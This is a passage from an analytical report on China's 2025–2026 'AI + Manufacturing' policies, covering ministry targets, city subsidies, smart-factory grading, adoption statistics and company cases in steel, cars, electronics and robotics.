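Sheehan was also concerned about funding. Government revenue had fallen from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025, and private investment in Chinese AI companies had dropped from $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Sheehan acknowledged that rich cities such as Shenzhen could still pay for trials, and that investors might return once Beijing's support was clear.

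Investors seem to have returned. AI companies in Beijing alone raised more than 95 billion yuan (about $14 billion) in the first half of 2026, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). That is more than Sheehan's total for the whole country in 2024, though the two sets of figures may not cover the same kinds of deal. This weakens the argument about private money, but the new investment does little for a poor city that wants to subsidise AI in its factories, or for a steel company without the engineers to install it.

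### Plans for sectors and cities

Within weeks, the NDRC and the National Energy Administration issued the first sector plan, a policy on AI in energy that mentions data 33 times, by Sheehan's count. MIIT's plan for manufacturing followed in January 2026, and other ministries have covered transport and recycling. In July the NDRC and other departments published an action plan for the sixth area, global cooperation, with measures on data, computing power and open source, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The body that oversees the central government's companies runs its own AI Plus campaign. It has told the companies to look for AI uses close to their main business and to invest in computing power, China Daily reports.

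Cities have chosen similar themes. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission lists separate plans for AI in manufacturing, embodied AI, open source and cloud computing. Chongqing's own five-year plan for AI also features embodied AI, along with agents for particular industries. In July 2026 Beijing's city government issued measures on agents that require each district to pick one priority area and to build agents into "intelligent terminal hardware". The wording closely follows the State Council's 70% target, which suggests that the city is responding to it. The overlap between cities risks the duplication that has troubled earlier Chinese industrial policies.

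National "pilot bases" are meant to limit such waste by letting companies test AI in a shared facility before they pay for it. China now has more than 30, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). The industrial internet company Inspur Yunzhou plans 20 demonstration projects in industrial software at a base under construction in Jinan, covering product design, production control and business management. The bases are also meant to turn successful trials into standards for other companies.

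### Official progress figures in 2026

Two ministries have published very different figures for the use of AI. In July, an MIIT official put "penetration" at just over 30% among major large and medium-sized companies, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). The NDRC put it above 80% in "key industries", according to Xinhua's December report. China has already passed the 2027 target if measured by the NDRC's figure, but is less than halfway to it by MIIT's.

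The gap probably exists because the NDRC uses a looser definition of use, or counts whole industries, as in the fifth row of the table above. A few months of growth can't plausibly explain it. Company size can't either, because large companies usually adopt new technology first, but MIIT's figure for them is lower than the NDRC's figure. The State Council's target is for devices and agents, which neither figure covers.

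Other official figures measure activity rather than results. The NDRC says the AI industry is growing by more than 30% a year, according to China Daily's *AI Trumpeted as Powerhouse of China's Economic Development* (2026). The National Bureau of Statistics (2026) reports that high-tech manufacturing output rose 13.3% in the first half of the year, helped by worldwide demand for AI chips. This growth comes from making AI hardware, which a country can do without using much AI itself.

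The statistics bureau also counts tokens, the fragments of text that AI models read and write, and puts national use at hundreds of trillions a day. Factories may account for very little of this. Doubao, best known as a consumer chatbot, handles more than 180 trillion tokens a day, according to the Beijing government. ZTE's Nanjing factory, which Xinhua presents as a leading example of industrial agents, uses about 9 billion a day in its supply chain, roughly 1/20,000 of Doubao's total.

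## The "AI + Manufacturing" plan of January 2026

MIIT and seven other bodies completed the "AI + Manufacturing" plan on 25 December 2025 and published it on 7 January 2026. The co-signers include the internet regulator, the National Data Administration and the body that oversees the central government's companies. The main text has 21 numbered measures. Appendix 1 gives guidance for five groups of industries, from raw materials to software, and Appendix 2 gives companies 29 points of advice on adopting AI.

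### The targets for 2027

By 2027 the ministries want China to have:

- three to five general-purpose large models in "deep application" in manufacturing, and industry models for every sector;
- 1,000 "high-level" industrial agents;
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets;
- 500 typical "application scenarios" in wide use, a scenario being one defined job for AI, such as checking welds;
- 1,000 benchmark companies for others to copy;
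- two or three globally influential "ecosystem-dominating" companies, on whose platforms many others build;
- a "secure and reliable supply" of key AI technology.

Most of these targets are for numbers of things that officials can select and list, so the ministries can reach 1,000 benchmark companies just by naming them. None of the targets is for defects, energy use or output per worker, whereas the pilot projects of Made in China 2025 had goals for costs and defect rates. MIIT promises a set of indicators for monitoring AI use, but the plan doesn't include them.

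The agent target is especially hard to interpret. ZTE has more than 80 agents in one factory, so a count of every agent in Chinese industry would probably pass 1,000 quickly. MIIT seems to be counting only agents that officials have chosen as examples. The target may also have been a late addition. A copy that the financial news service Cailian Press hosted on the day of publication has the other numerical targets but no figure for agents, and lacks the final text's passages on agent app stores and on agents working in groups.

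The plan sets no numerical target for "secure and reliable supply." Its section on computing covers chips for training and running models, AI servers, cloud operating systems and fast connections between chips, but MIIT doesn't specify how much of this equipment should be Chinese.

### Large models, small models and factory data

A large model can draw on knowledge from many factories, but it needs expensive chips and may respond too slowly to control a machine. A small model trained for one job can run on a modest computer next to the production line. MIIT wants factories to use both, and to divide the computing between the cloud, the factory site and the device.

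Models are trained and shrunk in the cloud. Appendix 2 names two methods for shrinking them: quantisation, which stores the model's parameters with fewer digits, and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. The smaller model then runs on site, where it can react without waiting for a distant data centre. In electronics, MIIT hopes for adjustments within milliseconds during the mounting, assembly and testing of components.

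Industry models also need data that factories have rarely organised for training. Temperature readings may sit in one system and maintenance records in another, while some of the most useful knowledge exists only in the heads of experienced workers. Under the plan's "Model-Data Resonance" initiative, officials first list the data that an industry's models require. Companies then turn their raw records into datasets, which developers use to train the models. The news site Huanqiu describes the intended result as a flywheel, in which models support applications, the applications produce new data, and the data improves the models.

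In the last step, specialist service providers take uses of AI that benchmark companies have shown to work and adapt them for other firms. The ministries also plan "in-depth tours", in which teams of experts visit industrial parks, and an online platform to match factories with suppliers. China Policy's *Beijing's special action to promote 'Artificial Intelligence + Manufacturing'* calls this a "benchmark-and-replicate" strategy.

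There is some evidence of copying, though it is vague. MIIT and five other departments named 34 flagship smart factories in November 2026, and these had helped nearly 4,000 other companies with digital upgrades, according to Global Times' *China unveils 34 new flagship enterprises to accelerate AI-driven transformation* (2026). This help could be anything from installing an AI system to giving a supplier some advice. Copied software may also not produce the same results, because a model trained on one furnace may perform badly on another with different ore, sensors and equipment. The plan allows for this by asking service providers to offer fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own data.

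### Steel, from sensor to process setting

For steel, MIIT wants public datasets and a series of models covering the whole production process. The models should monitor equipment in real time, adjust process settings, forecast the properties of the finished steel, trace defects to their causes and schedule production across the mill. Nanjing Steel and Huawei have developed a model called Yuanye that does the first two of these tasks.

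A blast furnace makes liquid iron by burning coke in a blast of hot air. The theoretical combustion temperature is over 2,000°C, and operators can't see what is happening inside. They used to judge the heat from the colour, brightness and shape of the flame, a skill that often took eight to ten years to learn, as Nanjing Daily reported in June 2026. They could check their judgement only when the iron came out.

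The new system works in stages:

1. More than 1,000 sensors measure temperature, pressure, gas flow and how fast the ore and coke sink through the furnace.
2. The mill's data platform collects these readings alongside data from steelmaking and rolling.
3. One part of the model makes exact calculations and another estimates probabilities. Together they forecast the furnace temperature for the next two hours.
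4. Operators use the forecast to change the settings. If a furnace is cooling, the usual remedies are to inject more coal or to raise the temperature of the air blast.
5. The sensors record what happens next, which gives the developers new data for improving the model.

People still make decisions in this process. Zhu (2026), in *活力中国调研行丨AI助力炼钢提“智”增“绿”*, a Xinhua report, describes the forecasts as a basis for decisions. In the next stage, where converters turn the iron into steel, the system warns staff of anything abnormal and guides them as they intervene.

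At Tangsteel, in Hebei province, the software also operates equipment. A converter blows oxygen through liquid iron to burn off carbon. Workers once tilted the vessel by hand to pour out the steel, and a small mistake could cause an accident. Now an operator presses a button and watches a screen while the mill's "one-click steelmaking" agent tilts the converter, according to Hebei Daily. The agent can also add materials and control the oxygen and argon.

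Tangsteel uses another system to schedule production around delivery dates, and the time from order to delivery for a coil of hot-rolled steel has fallen from 18 days to 12. At Xinda Steel, in the same region, a model analyses combustion in the stoves that heat air for the blast furnace. Wang (2026) reports in *唐山17个钢铁领域垂直大模型落地应用* that it has cut the stoves' gas use by more than 3%.

Companies claim large gains from such systems. Nanjing Steel told Nanjing Daily that the share of its iron in the top quality grade had risen from 80% to 99%, and that production costs had fallen by 200 yuan (about $30) a tonne. Tangsteel reports an 8.8% rise in converter productivity. No outside body appears to have checked these figures, and the companies don't separate the effect of AI from the effects of new equipment or different raw materials. Nanjing Steel's temperature forecasts are reportedly more than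 90% accurate, but neither account specifies how close a forecast must be to count as accurate.

Some official examples include doubtful claims. MIIT's news service describes a steelworks where an AI system weighs and cuts billets, the long bars that a mill later rolls into products. Engineers trained it on five years of production records and 2,000 pieces of expert advice, and it cuts with an error of less than 0.2%. The report describes this as less than the width of a hair, but 0.2% of a six-metre billet is 12 millimetres. It also credits the system with over 200 million yuan ($30 million) in benefits from cheaper ironmaking and lower fuel use. Ironmaking comes well before billet cutting, so the figure probably includes benefits from other changes at the plant.

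The label "large model" is also used loosely. Tangshan, the city where Tangsteel is based, counts 17 large models for steel. Those Wang describes include a camera system that grades scrap and a tool that forecasts prices, but smaller and older kinds of AI can do both jobs. TMTPost's *钢铁上市公司AI透视*, a review of listed steel companies by a Chinese business news site, concludes that these companies often mention AI in their reports but seldom use it on the production line.

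### Who pays and who acts

The plan has no budget of its own. MIIT tells departments to use existing funding channels and wants the National AI Industry Investment Fund to attract other investors. MIIT also encourages local governments to issue compute vouchers and "model vouchers", which help pay for the use of AI models.

Shanghai's rules show how a rich city has put this into practice. The city's economic commission published them in July 2026 as *上海市进一步推动“AI+制造”发展的若干措施* ("measures to further promote AI + manufacturing"). They set maximum payments for different activities:

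| What the city supports | Maximum payment |
|---|---|
| Renting computing power to develop or use industrial models and agents | 40 million yuan ($6 million) |
| Research on core technology, such as industrial models and agents | 20 million yuan ($3 million) |
| Building a shared base for testing AI in manufacturing | 20 million yuan ($3 million) |
| Becoming a model of AI use across the whole production process | 20 million yuan ($3 million) |
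| Putting robots with embodied AI to work in real factories | 10 million yuan ($1.5 million) |
| Developing security systems for industrial models and agents | 10 million yuan ($1.5 million) |
| Using another company's large model in industry | 5 million yuan ($750,000) |
| Buying high-quality training data | 5 million yuan ($750,000) |

A company can claim the computing subsidy only if it rents from an unrelated supplier, which makes it harder to collect public money by paying a subsidiary. The highest subsidy limits favour companies that develop models or run large projects. A small parts maker is more likely to benefit from the free trials and token vouchers that Shanghai encourages cloud platforms to offer. Poorer cities may struggle to match these payments.

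The ministries also want to create early customers for AI products. Existing policies support the first buyers of new equipment, materials and software, known as "first-instance, first-batch and first-version" products. The first buyer of an AI-controlled machine tool takes the risk that it will fail, and later buyers learn from the result. MIIT wants to use these policies for AI and to run large demonstrations of new products.

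Under the plan, companies owned by the central government are to try AI early and offer their operations as large test sites. Their technology subsidiaries and the telecoms operators are also supposed to provide AI services to other manufacturers. China Policy finds that state-owned companies and large private ones, such as Huawei and the battery maker CATL, already account for most adoption. They tend to use AI for single tasks, particularly visual inspection, and less often to connect a whole process. Relying on these large companies lets MIIT test AI at scale quickly, but the results may not transfer to a workshop with 50 employees.

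### The advice to companies

In Appendix 2, MIIT first advises companies to assess their equipment, networks and data before choosing an AI system, and to replace or upgrade "dumb equipment", machines that can't collect or send the data AI needs. Adding sensors may be enough. It then advises companies to start using AI in management and product design, and to move on to testing and production later. A company can still catch a design error before it makes the part.

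The next task is to organise the company's knowledge into three libraries: one for technical principles and drawings, one for simulations, and one for practical experience, such as past faults and operating tricks. MIIT also suggests appointing a chief data officer. It advises most companies to rent computing power from the cloud, while those with good digital systems and sensitive data can build their own.

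MIIT recommends that companies use mature models that other companies have already tested, and start with the cheapest ways of adapting them. A company can write better prompts, or connect the model to a database so that it looks up facts before answering. If that isn't enough, it can retrain a small part of the model, and then the whole model if necessary. MIIT suggests further training on a small number of labelled images for finding defects, and retraining the entire model on the production line's history for scheduling.

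MIIT advises companies to set measurable goals before they choose a model. These might be the number of design proposals and the share that engineers accept, or the rates of missed faults and false alarms in production. It also advises a trial in the real production environment before full use, followed by regular reviews of accuracy, speed, cost and safety. This advice is sensible, and more useful than the headline targets for finding out whether AI helps a factory. But it is voluntary, and MIIT doesn't ask companies to publish the results.

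### Safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from attack). The plan's main provisions lean towards security. MIIT calls for research on detecting deepfakes, protecting industrial models and training data, and spotting inputs designed to fool a model. It also promises standards for sorting AI systems by risk, a system to monitor threats, emergency procedures, and guidelines for sharing information about risks.

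Other measures deal with errors and security. Developers should correct mistakes in training data and improve the databases that models draw on, to reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). MIIT encourages companies to test their models regularly for hallucinations, accuracy and robustness. Filters should check a model's inputs and outputs so that a factory can block malicious commands and abnormal results. Companies must also protect their industrial control systems under existing cybersecurity rules.

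The ministries want to sort AI agents into risk grades and explore ways of registering them, checking their identities and controlling what they can access. These measures could matter when a manufacturer's AI purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's AI sales agent. The plan doesn't define the grades or set a date for the system.

The document leaves out several safeguards that would matter if AI controlled a furnace or a chemical plant. It doesn't list actions that need a person's approval or require a way for staff to override the system. MIIT sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require an independent test before a model takes control of equipment. The document also doesn't specify who is liable if a model causes an accident. General Chinese laws on workplace safety still apply, but they don't settle how much control a factory should give an AI agent.

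The plan also does not address job losses, even though the State Council had asked officials five months earlier to assess the employment risks of AI. It has measures for training workers and forecasting demand for AI specialists, but none for people whose jobs disappear. It has no provisions on the wider dangers of highly capable general-purpose models, such as their possible use in building weapons. According to TMTPost, an MIIT vice-minister announced a pilot programme for reviewing the ethics of AI in July 2026, but the outlet did not report whether the programme would cover factories.

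### Data, errors and cost

Many companies have good reasons not to share their data. A steelmaker's records can reveal how it mixes its ore and which customers reject its products, which a competitor could use. Nanjing Steel valued the data on its books at 23 million yuan ($3.4 million) in 2025, while it estimates that AI in ore mixing alone saves it more than 300 million yuan ($45 million) a year. Book value is a poor guide to what data would sell for, but the gap suggests why a mill might prefer to keep its data to itself. The company can also sell AI services without sharing the underlying data, and Zhu reports that it serves more than 2,000 companies.

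MIIT's main response is to create groups of companies that build datasets together. In March 2026 it launched a programme in which large steel and car companies bring in suppliers, research institutes and AI developers, as China Electronics News reported. The groups are supposed to agree on data standards and build trusted platforms for exchanging data. This may work between a carmaker and its suppliers, since the carmaker can make cooperation a condition of doing business. It will be harder between rival steelmakers, and suppliers may worry that a powerful customer will use their data to demand lower prices.

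Errors are a problem even when a model is accurate by ordinary standards. Nanjing Steel's system for finding flaws in metal reportedly recognises 98.5% of them, with a false-alarm rate below 2%. If it inspects 10,000 parts, 100 of them flawed, and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones, it will find about 98 flawed parts but also reject 198 good ones, so about two out of three alarms will be false. The system is still useful, because a worker can check some 300 rejected parts far faster than all 10,000. When a model changes furnace settings by itself, workers have less time to catch its mistakes.

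The plan reduces this risk by combining AI with physical knowledge of the process, and by encouraging small models for narrow jobs. For instance, engineers can use an equation for heat loss to reject an impossible temperature forecast. These methods seem better suited to process control than a general chatbot. But MIIT lists real-time performance and reliability among the technical problems companies and universities still have to solve, which is a reason to treat the goal of "deep application" by 2027 with some caution.

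For small companies, the largest costs may come before they use any AI. Compute vouchers don't pay for sensors, a worker to label data or production downtime during installation. Zhang and Liang, writing in Economic Daily, a state newspaper, propose vouchers for digital services as well as computing. They advise small manufacturers to begin with cheap, proven uses such as inspection, sorting and warehouse scheduling rather than follow fashion. MIIT instead advises starting with management and design, though this is of little use to a business with no design department.

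Renting AI by the month could reduce companies' initial spending on computers and software. In October 2026 MIIT, the NDRC and six other bodies published a plan for basic industrial products and technologies to 2030, which promotes models and agents as services. Pan Helin, an economist on one of MIIT's expert committees, told National Business Daily that these services would make it easier for small and medium-sized companies to adopt AI. Companies would still need to fit sensors to machines that lack them before an agent could use data from those machines.

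### The car industry's plan

MIIT and three other bodies issued a plan for digitalising the car industry on 30 December 2025, a week before they published the broader one. MERICS's *Digitalization of China's auto industry + Concentrated solar power* explains that the car plan has clearer measures of success. By 2027, output per worker in the industry should be 10% higher than in 2025, and the time to develop and deliver products should fall by 20%. Carmakers should also rise one level on China's five-level scale for smart manufacturing.

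The productivity target isn't very demanding. Two years of growth at the 2025 rate for the whole Chinese economy would raise output per worker by more than 12%. The two measures may not be directly comparable, but carmakers could plausibly reach the target without much help from AI. Moving up a level may be harder, since even BYD, China's best-known maker of electric cars, has reached only the third level.

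The industry's main weakness is its suppliers. MERICS finds that many small parts makers have only basic communications and use machines that can't process complex data. Companies also keep their data in separate systems, so a carmaker may not learn of a problem at a supplier until a delivery is late. The plan covers joint product development, supply chains that share data, and digital twins, which are computer models of a factory that update as conditions change. Appendix 1 of the "AI + Manufacturing" plan adds AI tools that propose car body shapes and test their strength and air resistance, and production lines that factories can rearrange for different car models.

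The car plan has no penalties for companies that fall behind. MERICS expects central government support to favour companies that digitalise and join the shared supply chain, which could put weaker ones under pressure. Western carmakers could integrate more closely with Chinese suppliers to help match their local rivals' short development times, but they would have to share more of their data.

### What has happened since January 2026

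Much of the work so far has been further planning. In January, MIIT published a companion policy on linking AI with the industrial internet, the networks that connect machines and factory software (China Electronics News, *深化AI与工业互联网融合应用 一体推进新型工业化*, 2026). On 28 April, MIIT and the National Data Administration launched the 2026 round of Model-Data Resonance in 20 sectors (Trivium China, *MIIT and NDA launch nationwide industrial training data push*, 2026). The agencies want models, data and applications to be reinforcing one another by the end of the year (Tang, *New AI Model-data Resonance Initiative Launched*, 2026). In June, Shanxi province began its own version, whose focus includes coal, steel and machine tools, according to Taiyuan Daily. Cailian Press reported the same month that MIIT and the culture ministry had promised AI guides for individual consumer-goods industries.

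Some local governments published plans before the national one. Shanghai's three-year programme, *上海市加快推动“AI+制造”发展的实施方案* ("implementation plan for accelerating AI + manufacturing"), came out in August 2025 with targets of 3,000 manufacturers using AI, ten benchmark industry models and 100 demonstration scenarios. Chongqing's economic commission issued its own plan on 30 December. It includes two targets that factories could meet with little AI: 90% of larger industrial companies using digital design tools by 2027, and 75% of key processes running under computer control.

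Software companies are also offering more agents. At an industry fair in Shanghai in October, Black Lake Technologies showed more than ten, which handle price quotations, engineering, scheduling and order tracking, according to Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026). The agents share information about each order, so a change in one step can alter the plans for later ones. Linking steps this way is closer to the connected production in MIIT's plan than using a camera to check one part, though a display at a fair isn't evidence of how well the agents work in a factory.

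In the most recent official count, from 30 November 2026, MIIT's news service reported more than 1,000 AI application scenarios in 20 industries and over 100 industrial agents that officials had selected and promoted. The number of scenarios is already twice the 2027 target of 500, but the target covers only "typical" scenarios in wide use, and the report doesn't include a count of those. The number of agents is about a tenth of the target of 1,000. The report gives no current totals for datasets or industry models, only the 2027 goals.

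MIIT is also drafting a policy on "next-generation smart manufacturing". Its chief engineer, Wang Weiming, said in October that the ministry would encourage companies to build industrial datasets, develop models for particular industries and explore operating systems for AI in factories, according to China Daily's *Policy to spur next-gen smart plants* (2026). The January plan already includes the first two measures.

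## Smart factories and the measured use of AI in them

China's main official measure of progress inside factories is a grading scheme. MIIT and five other government bodies announced it in October 2024, according to Xinhua's *China to roll out gradient cultivation system for smart factories* (2024). The four grades are basic, advanced, excellence and leading. Most factories in the scheme hold the basic grade, which doesn't require AI.

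### What each grade requires

The scheme relies on MIIT's guide to smart manufacturing, *智能制造典型场景参考指引（2025年版）* (2025), which divides factory work into 40 standard "scenarios", such as planning a plant's layout, scheduling a workshop or inspecting products on the line. MIIT's *智能工厂梯度培育要素条件（2025年版）* (2025) sets the conditions for each grade. The maturity levels in the table come from the five-level national scale that MIIT also uses in its plan for the car industry.

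| Grade | Who awards it | Minimum maturity level | Performance | Use of AI | Factories by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | The company rates itself | 2 | Above the provincial average for the industry | None required | Over 56,000 |
| Advanced | Provinces and central state-owned groups | 2 | Among the best in the province | Some "intelligent" applications in key scenarios | Over 9,000 |
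| Excellence | MIIT and five other bodies | 3 | Among the best in China | At least 20% of scenarios | Over 500 |
| Leading | MIIT and other bodies, with a national expert committee | 4 | Among the best in the world | At least 60% of scenarios | 15 |

A basic factory collects its core data in real time, automates its key production steps and manages production and business with software. An advanced factory also connects these systems, so that a change in orders reaches the people planning production. MIIT expects excellence-grade factories to share data across design, production and business, and encourages them to use digital twins. Leading factories are supposed to invent new ways of manufacturing, including lines that switch products without stopping.

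If MIIT counts all 40 scenarios, an excellence factory needs AI in eight of them and a leading factory in 24. A factory could qualify with AI in fewer scenarios if only those it has built count. The criteria set no minimum for how much of a job AI must do before the scenario counts.

Xinhua's *China deepens AI integration in manufacturing amid industry boom* (2026) reports the totals and attributes them to MIIT. Because an advanced factory must first rate itself as basic, the 56,000 basic factories may include the 9,000 advanced ones. Either way, fewer than 1% of graded factories hold one of the two grades that require a minimum share of AI.

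The basic grade is also growing much faster than the others. In early June, GMT8 Press' *Our country has established a four-level intelligent factory system* (2026) put the ministry's count at over 35,000 basic and 8,200 advanced factories, while the totals for the top two grades were the same as in the later count. The June figures may have been some months old. Under MIIT's notice for the 2025 round, *关于开展2025年度智能工厂梯度培育行动的通知* (2025), provinces organise companies to assess themselves for the basic grade. The total can therefore jump when a province runs a campaign, even if little has changed in the factories.

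Some of the 15 leading factories may still be working towards the standard. GMT8 Press describes them as companies on a "cultivation list", and under MIIT's *关于开展2024年度智能工厂梯度培育行动的通知* (2024), they carry out construction under expert guidance after being chosen. State broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports that AI agents cover more than 70% of business scenarios in these factories. Since the grade calls for AI in at least 60%, the figure mostly reflects how officials chose them.

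### How many manufacturers use AI

MIIT's July 2026 figure for AI use, over 30%, applies to manufacturers "above designated size", according to Yicai's *工信部：上半年规模以上制造业企业AI技术应用普及率超过30%* (2026). This statistical category covers companies with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million), according to China Daily's *White paper details Shanghai's rise as AI manufacturing hub* (2026). English-language reports often call these companies "major" or "large", but one near the threshold may have only a few dozen workers.

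The ministry's chief engineer, who announced the figure, didn't define "use". The figure could include both a company that runs its whole plant with AI and one with a single inspection camera, and perhaps even one whose sales staff write emails with a chatbot.

A state research centre for industrial information security found that 34.2% of manufacturers used AI in "key scenarios" in the first half of 2026, up 5.5 percentage points in a year (reported in Ma and Wang, 2026, *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%*). Only 10.6% of manufacturers above the revenue threshold used large models in their business. This suggests that most industrial AI in China is still of the older, narrower kinds, such as machine vision and forecasting.

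Companies probably supplied these figures themselves. In 2022 Jiangsu province's industry department told its industrial companies to complete a self-assessment on the same centre's online platform, and the centre published the platform's national and provincial results each October. If the centre still collects data this way, the 34.2% figure depends on what each company counts as AI.

Digital equipment is far more common than AI. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, found that 89.6% of major industrial companies had made digital upgrades by December 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's manufacturing digital drive reaches mass adoption stage* (2026). Fewer companies have digitized production than office work. *数智跃升 中国制造业两化融合发展水平达67.1* (Wang and Ma, 2026) reports the research centre's figures: 86.3% of companies had gone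 digital in research and design, 81.4% in management and 69.5% in production.

An outside estimate is much higher. The market research company IDC found that 47.5% of Chinese industrial companies used large models and agents in 2025, up from 9.6% in 2024, according to China Daily (2025). The share using them in several parts of the business rose from 1.7% to 35%.

| What is counted | Share | Date | Who counted |
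|---|---|---|---|
| Major industrial companies with digital upgrades | 89.6% | December 2025 | CAICT |
| Manufacturers above the revenue threshold that use AI | Over 30% | Mid-2026 | MIIT |
| Manufacturers that use AI in key scenarios | 34.2% | Mid-2026 | State research centre |
| Manufacturers above the threshold that use large models | 10.6% | Mid-2026 | State research centre |
| Industrial companies that use large models and agents | 47.5% | 2025 | IDC |

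IDC's figure is more than four times the official one for large models, although it is a year older. Adoption can't have fallen that far, so the two figures must cover different companies or measure different things. A survey would give a high number if it reached mainly big technology buyers or counted trials. The official figure is the safer guide to how many ordinary manufacturers have deployed large models, since the government has little reason to understate it.

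Officials also link the growth to their own policy. In December 2026 an MIIT director said that AI use had passed 30% since the ministry's AI and manufacturing initiative began in late 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). But the research centre's figures imply that 28.7% of manufacturers were already using AI in key scenarios a year before its latest count, and therefore that most of today's users started before the initiative.

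China's rates aren't comparable with the usual American and European ones. Eurostat surveys companies with ten or more employees, and the US Census Bureau includes even smaller businesses. Both therefore count many companies below China's revenue threshold, and small companies tend to adopt new technology late.

### A robot in a headlight factory

At an industry fair in Shanghai in October 2026, the Chinese company JAKA Robotics showed a humanoid robot on wheels sorting parts among tightly packed bins. The robot uses embodied AI to recognise an object, choose where to grip it and put it in the right place. Li Zhipeng, JAKA's head of solutions, told Xinhua that the system had already worked well at a headlight factory owned by a leading car-parts maker, where the time to handle each bin fell from 105 seconds to 28.

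Cutting the time per bin from 105 seconds to 28 lets the robot handle about 129 bins an hour instead of about 34, or 3.75 times as many. Li said the improvement came "after on-site iteration", which suggests that 105 seconds was the robot's own early performance. If so, the comparison shows how fast JAKA's engineers improved the robot, which would still be slower than a person who took 25 seconds a bin.

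The calculation also assumes that the robot never stops or makes a mistake. If it runs for 80% of each hour, the total drops to 103 bins. If workers have to sort out one in ten of those, 93 are left. The gain also depends on the next station. If that station accepts only 60 bins an hour, the faster robot adds only 26 bins an hour to the factory's output. Li gave no figures for stoppages, errors or cost, so nobody outside the two companies can work out whether the robot pays for itself.

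Li also said that setting up the robot for a new job now took 57 days, down from 12 months. This could matter more than the speed, because a factory that frequently changes its products has to pay engineers to reprogram its robots each time. A shorter set-up would make automation worthwhile for smaller orders.

### A dark factory for air conditioners

A "dark" or "lights-out" factory has so few people on its production lines that it can run without lighting. TCL, a Chinese electronics company, has three at an industrial park in Guangzhou, where an air conditioner comes off an unmanned assembly line every seven seconds, according to China Daily's *AI boosts China's smart manufacturing pivot* (2026). The park has 32,000 sensors and more than 2,000 AI agents.

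Running in the dark is evidence that a factory is automated, but the factory can still use little AI, because conveyors and fixed-program robots don't need light either. Li Xin'an, who manages TCL's air-conditioning division in Guangzhou, says the agents are especially important in inspection. Infrared sensors look for refrigerant leaks, and cameras check for tiny flaws under specialised lighting. Many factories used to need their lights on partly because people did such checks by eye.

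A line that makes one air conditioner every seven seconds would make about 4.5 million a year if it never stopped. The first phase of the park can make 8 million a year, but TCL expected to make only about 4 million in 2026. The first phase cost nearly 2 billion yuan ($297 million), or about 250 yuan ($37) for each air conditioner it could make in a year and about 500 yuan for each one TCL planned to make. Automated plants are expensive to leave idle because a company can cut workers' shifts when orders fall, but it has already paid for the machines.

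The park is new, so TCL has no earlier results from the same site to compare. All of the figures are the company's own.

### Scheduling by agents

Black Lake Technologies showed its scheduling and order-tracking agents at the same fair as JAKA. Its founder, Zhou Yuxiang, told Xinhua that such systems store experience that used to belong to individual employees. Xinhua's report includes no customer results.

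*工业智能创新发展报告（2026年）* (CAICT, 2026) uses a hypothetical chemical plant to show how agents might schedule work. A dispatcher asks for the plan that will use the least energy over the next four hours without harming quality. One agent interprets the request and splits it into tasks for specialist agents. They generate several sets of control settings and test each in a digital twin, which rejects any that would break a safety limit or spoil the product. An engineer then approves the best plan before it goes to the control system, and the results feed into the next round. CAICT added the human approval, which MIIT's "AI + Manufacturing" plan doesn't require.

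SAIC-GM-Wuling, a Chinese-American carmaker, has a working system with some of the same features. On a normal production line, every car passes through the same stations in the same order, so adding a model can mean stopping the line and buying new tools. The company moved much of the work to 78 separate "islands". Automated vehicles travel between them, while scheduling software matches each car to its parts, chooses its route and loads the right program into the machines. CAICT reports that the plant can build 24 models in 919 configurations and finishes a car every 24 seconds. It gives no figure for the old line, and it describes the software as distributed control rather than a group of agents.

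The scheduling software at the Gui'an tyre plant cut a 24-hour job to one hour, but production improved much less. According to the World Economic Forum, the plant's use of its capacity rose by 7% and on-time delivery improved by 12%. Scheduling was only one of several limits on production, and the software doesn't shorten the time rubber takes to cure.

### Inspection and design

BOE, one of the world's largest makers of display screens, used to need 36 inspection engineers a day, working in three shifts, on an average line. Each one took months to train. BOE now uses deep learning, AI that learns patterns from examples, to find and classify more than 100 types of defect on a single large screen. A second system compares the defects with production records and machine settings to trace their cause, and BOE uses the results to guide changes to the process.

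CAICT reports that BOE's defect rate fell by 75%, production line efficiency rose by 56%, and the number of people in inspection and repair fell by more than 60%. The system identifies defects with 96% accuracy. Among the factories described here, BOE's provides the strongest evidence that AI improved the product itself, because BOE uses the inspection results to prevent faults as well as to sort good screens from bad. But CAICT presents the case as a model for others and doesn't separate the AI's effect from that of other changes on the line.

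Smaller gains can require a lot of preparation. Ruilijie, a metal-parts factory in Qingdao, makes front panels for washing machines. Its AI programming system has cut about a week from developing each new order and reduced defects, saving over 3 million yuan ($450,000) a year, the plant's manager says in Xinhua's *대기업 3분의 1 이상 도입...中 제조업에 부는 AI 바람* (2026), a Korean-language report. To prepare for this, 80 people spent a year collecting, cleaning and standardising technical drawings. If each person cost the company 100,000 yuan, preparing the data alone cost 8 million yuan, which would take more than two and a half years to recover from the savings.

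### Shanghai's programme

Shanghai has 28 excellence factories and two leading ones, the most of any Chinese city, according to Xinhua. The city's industry for designing and installing smart manufacturing systems is worth more than 60 billion yuan ($8.9 billion), and its output of smart manufacturing equipment exceeds 150 billion yuan.

Shanghai is stricter than the national government about the advanced grade. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于开展2025年度上海市先进级智能工厂申报工作的通知* (2025) generally requires applicants to have a maturity rating of three, although they assess it themselves. Companies with the city's older smart-factory title don't apply again, which suggests that some of the new grades are renamed old titles.

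Shanghai limits the number of candidates for the top two grades. The commission's *关于开展2026年度卓越级智能工厂、领航级智能工厂申报工作的通知* (2026) allows each district to recommend up to six factories for the excellence grade and one for the leading grade, ranked in order of preference. Projects from an earlier national demonstration scheme that have passed local inspection don't count towards the limit of six. Districts are to inspect some of the candidates, and MIIT's experts then review the applications and make spot checks.

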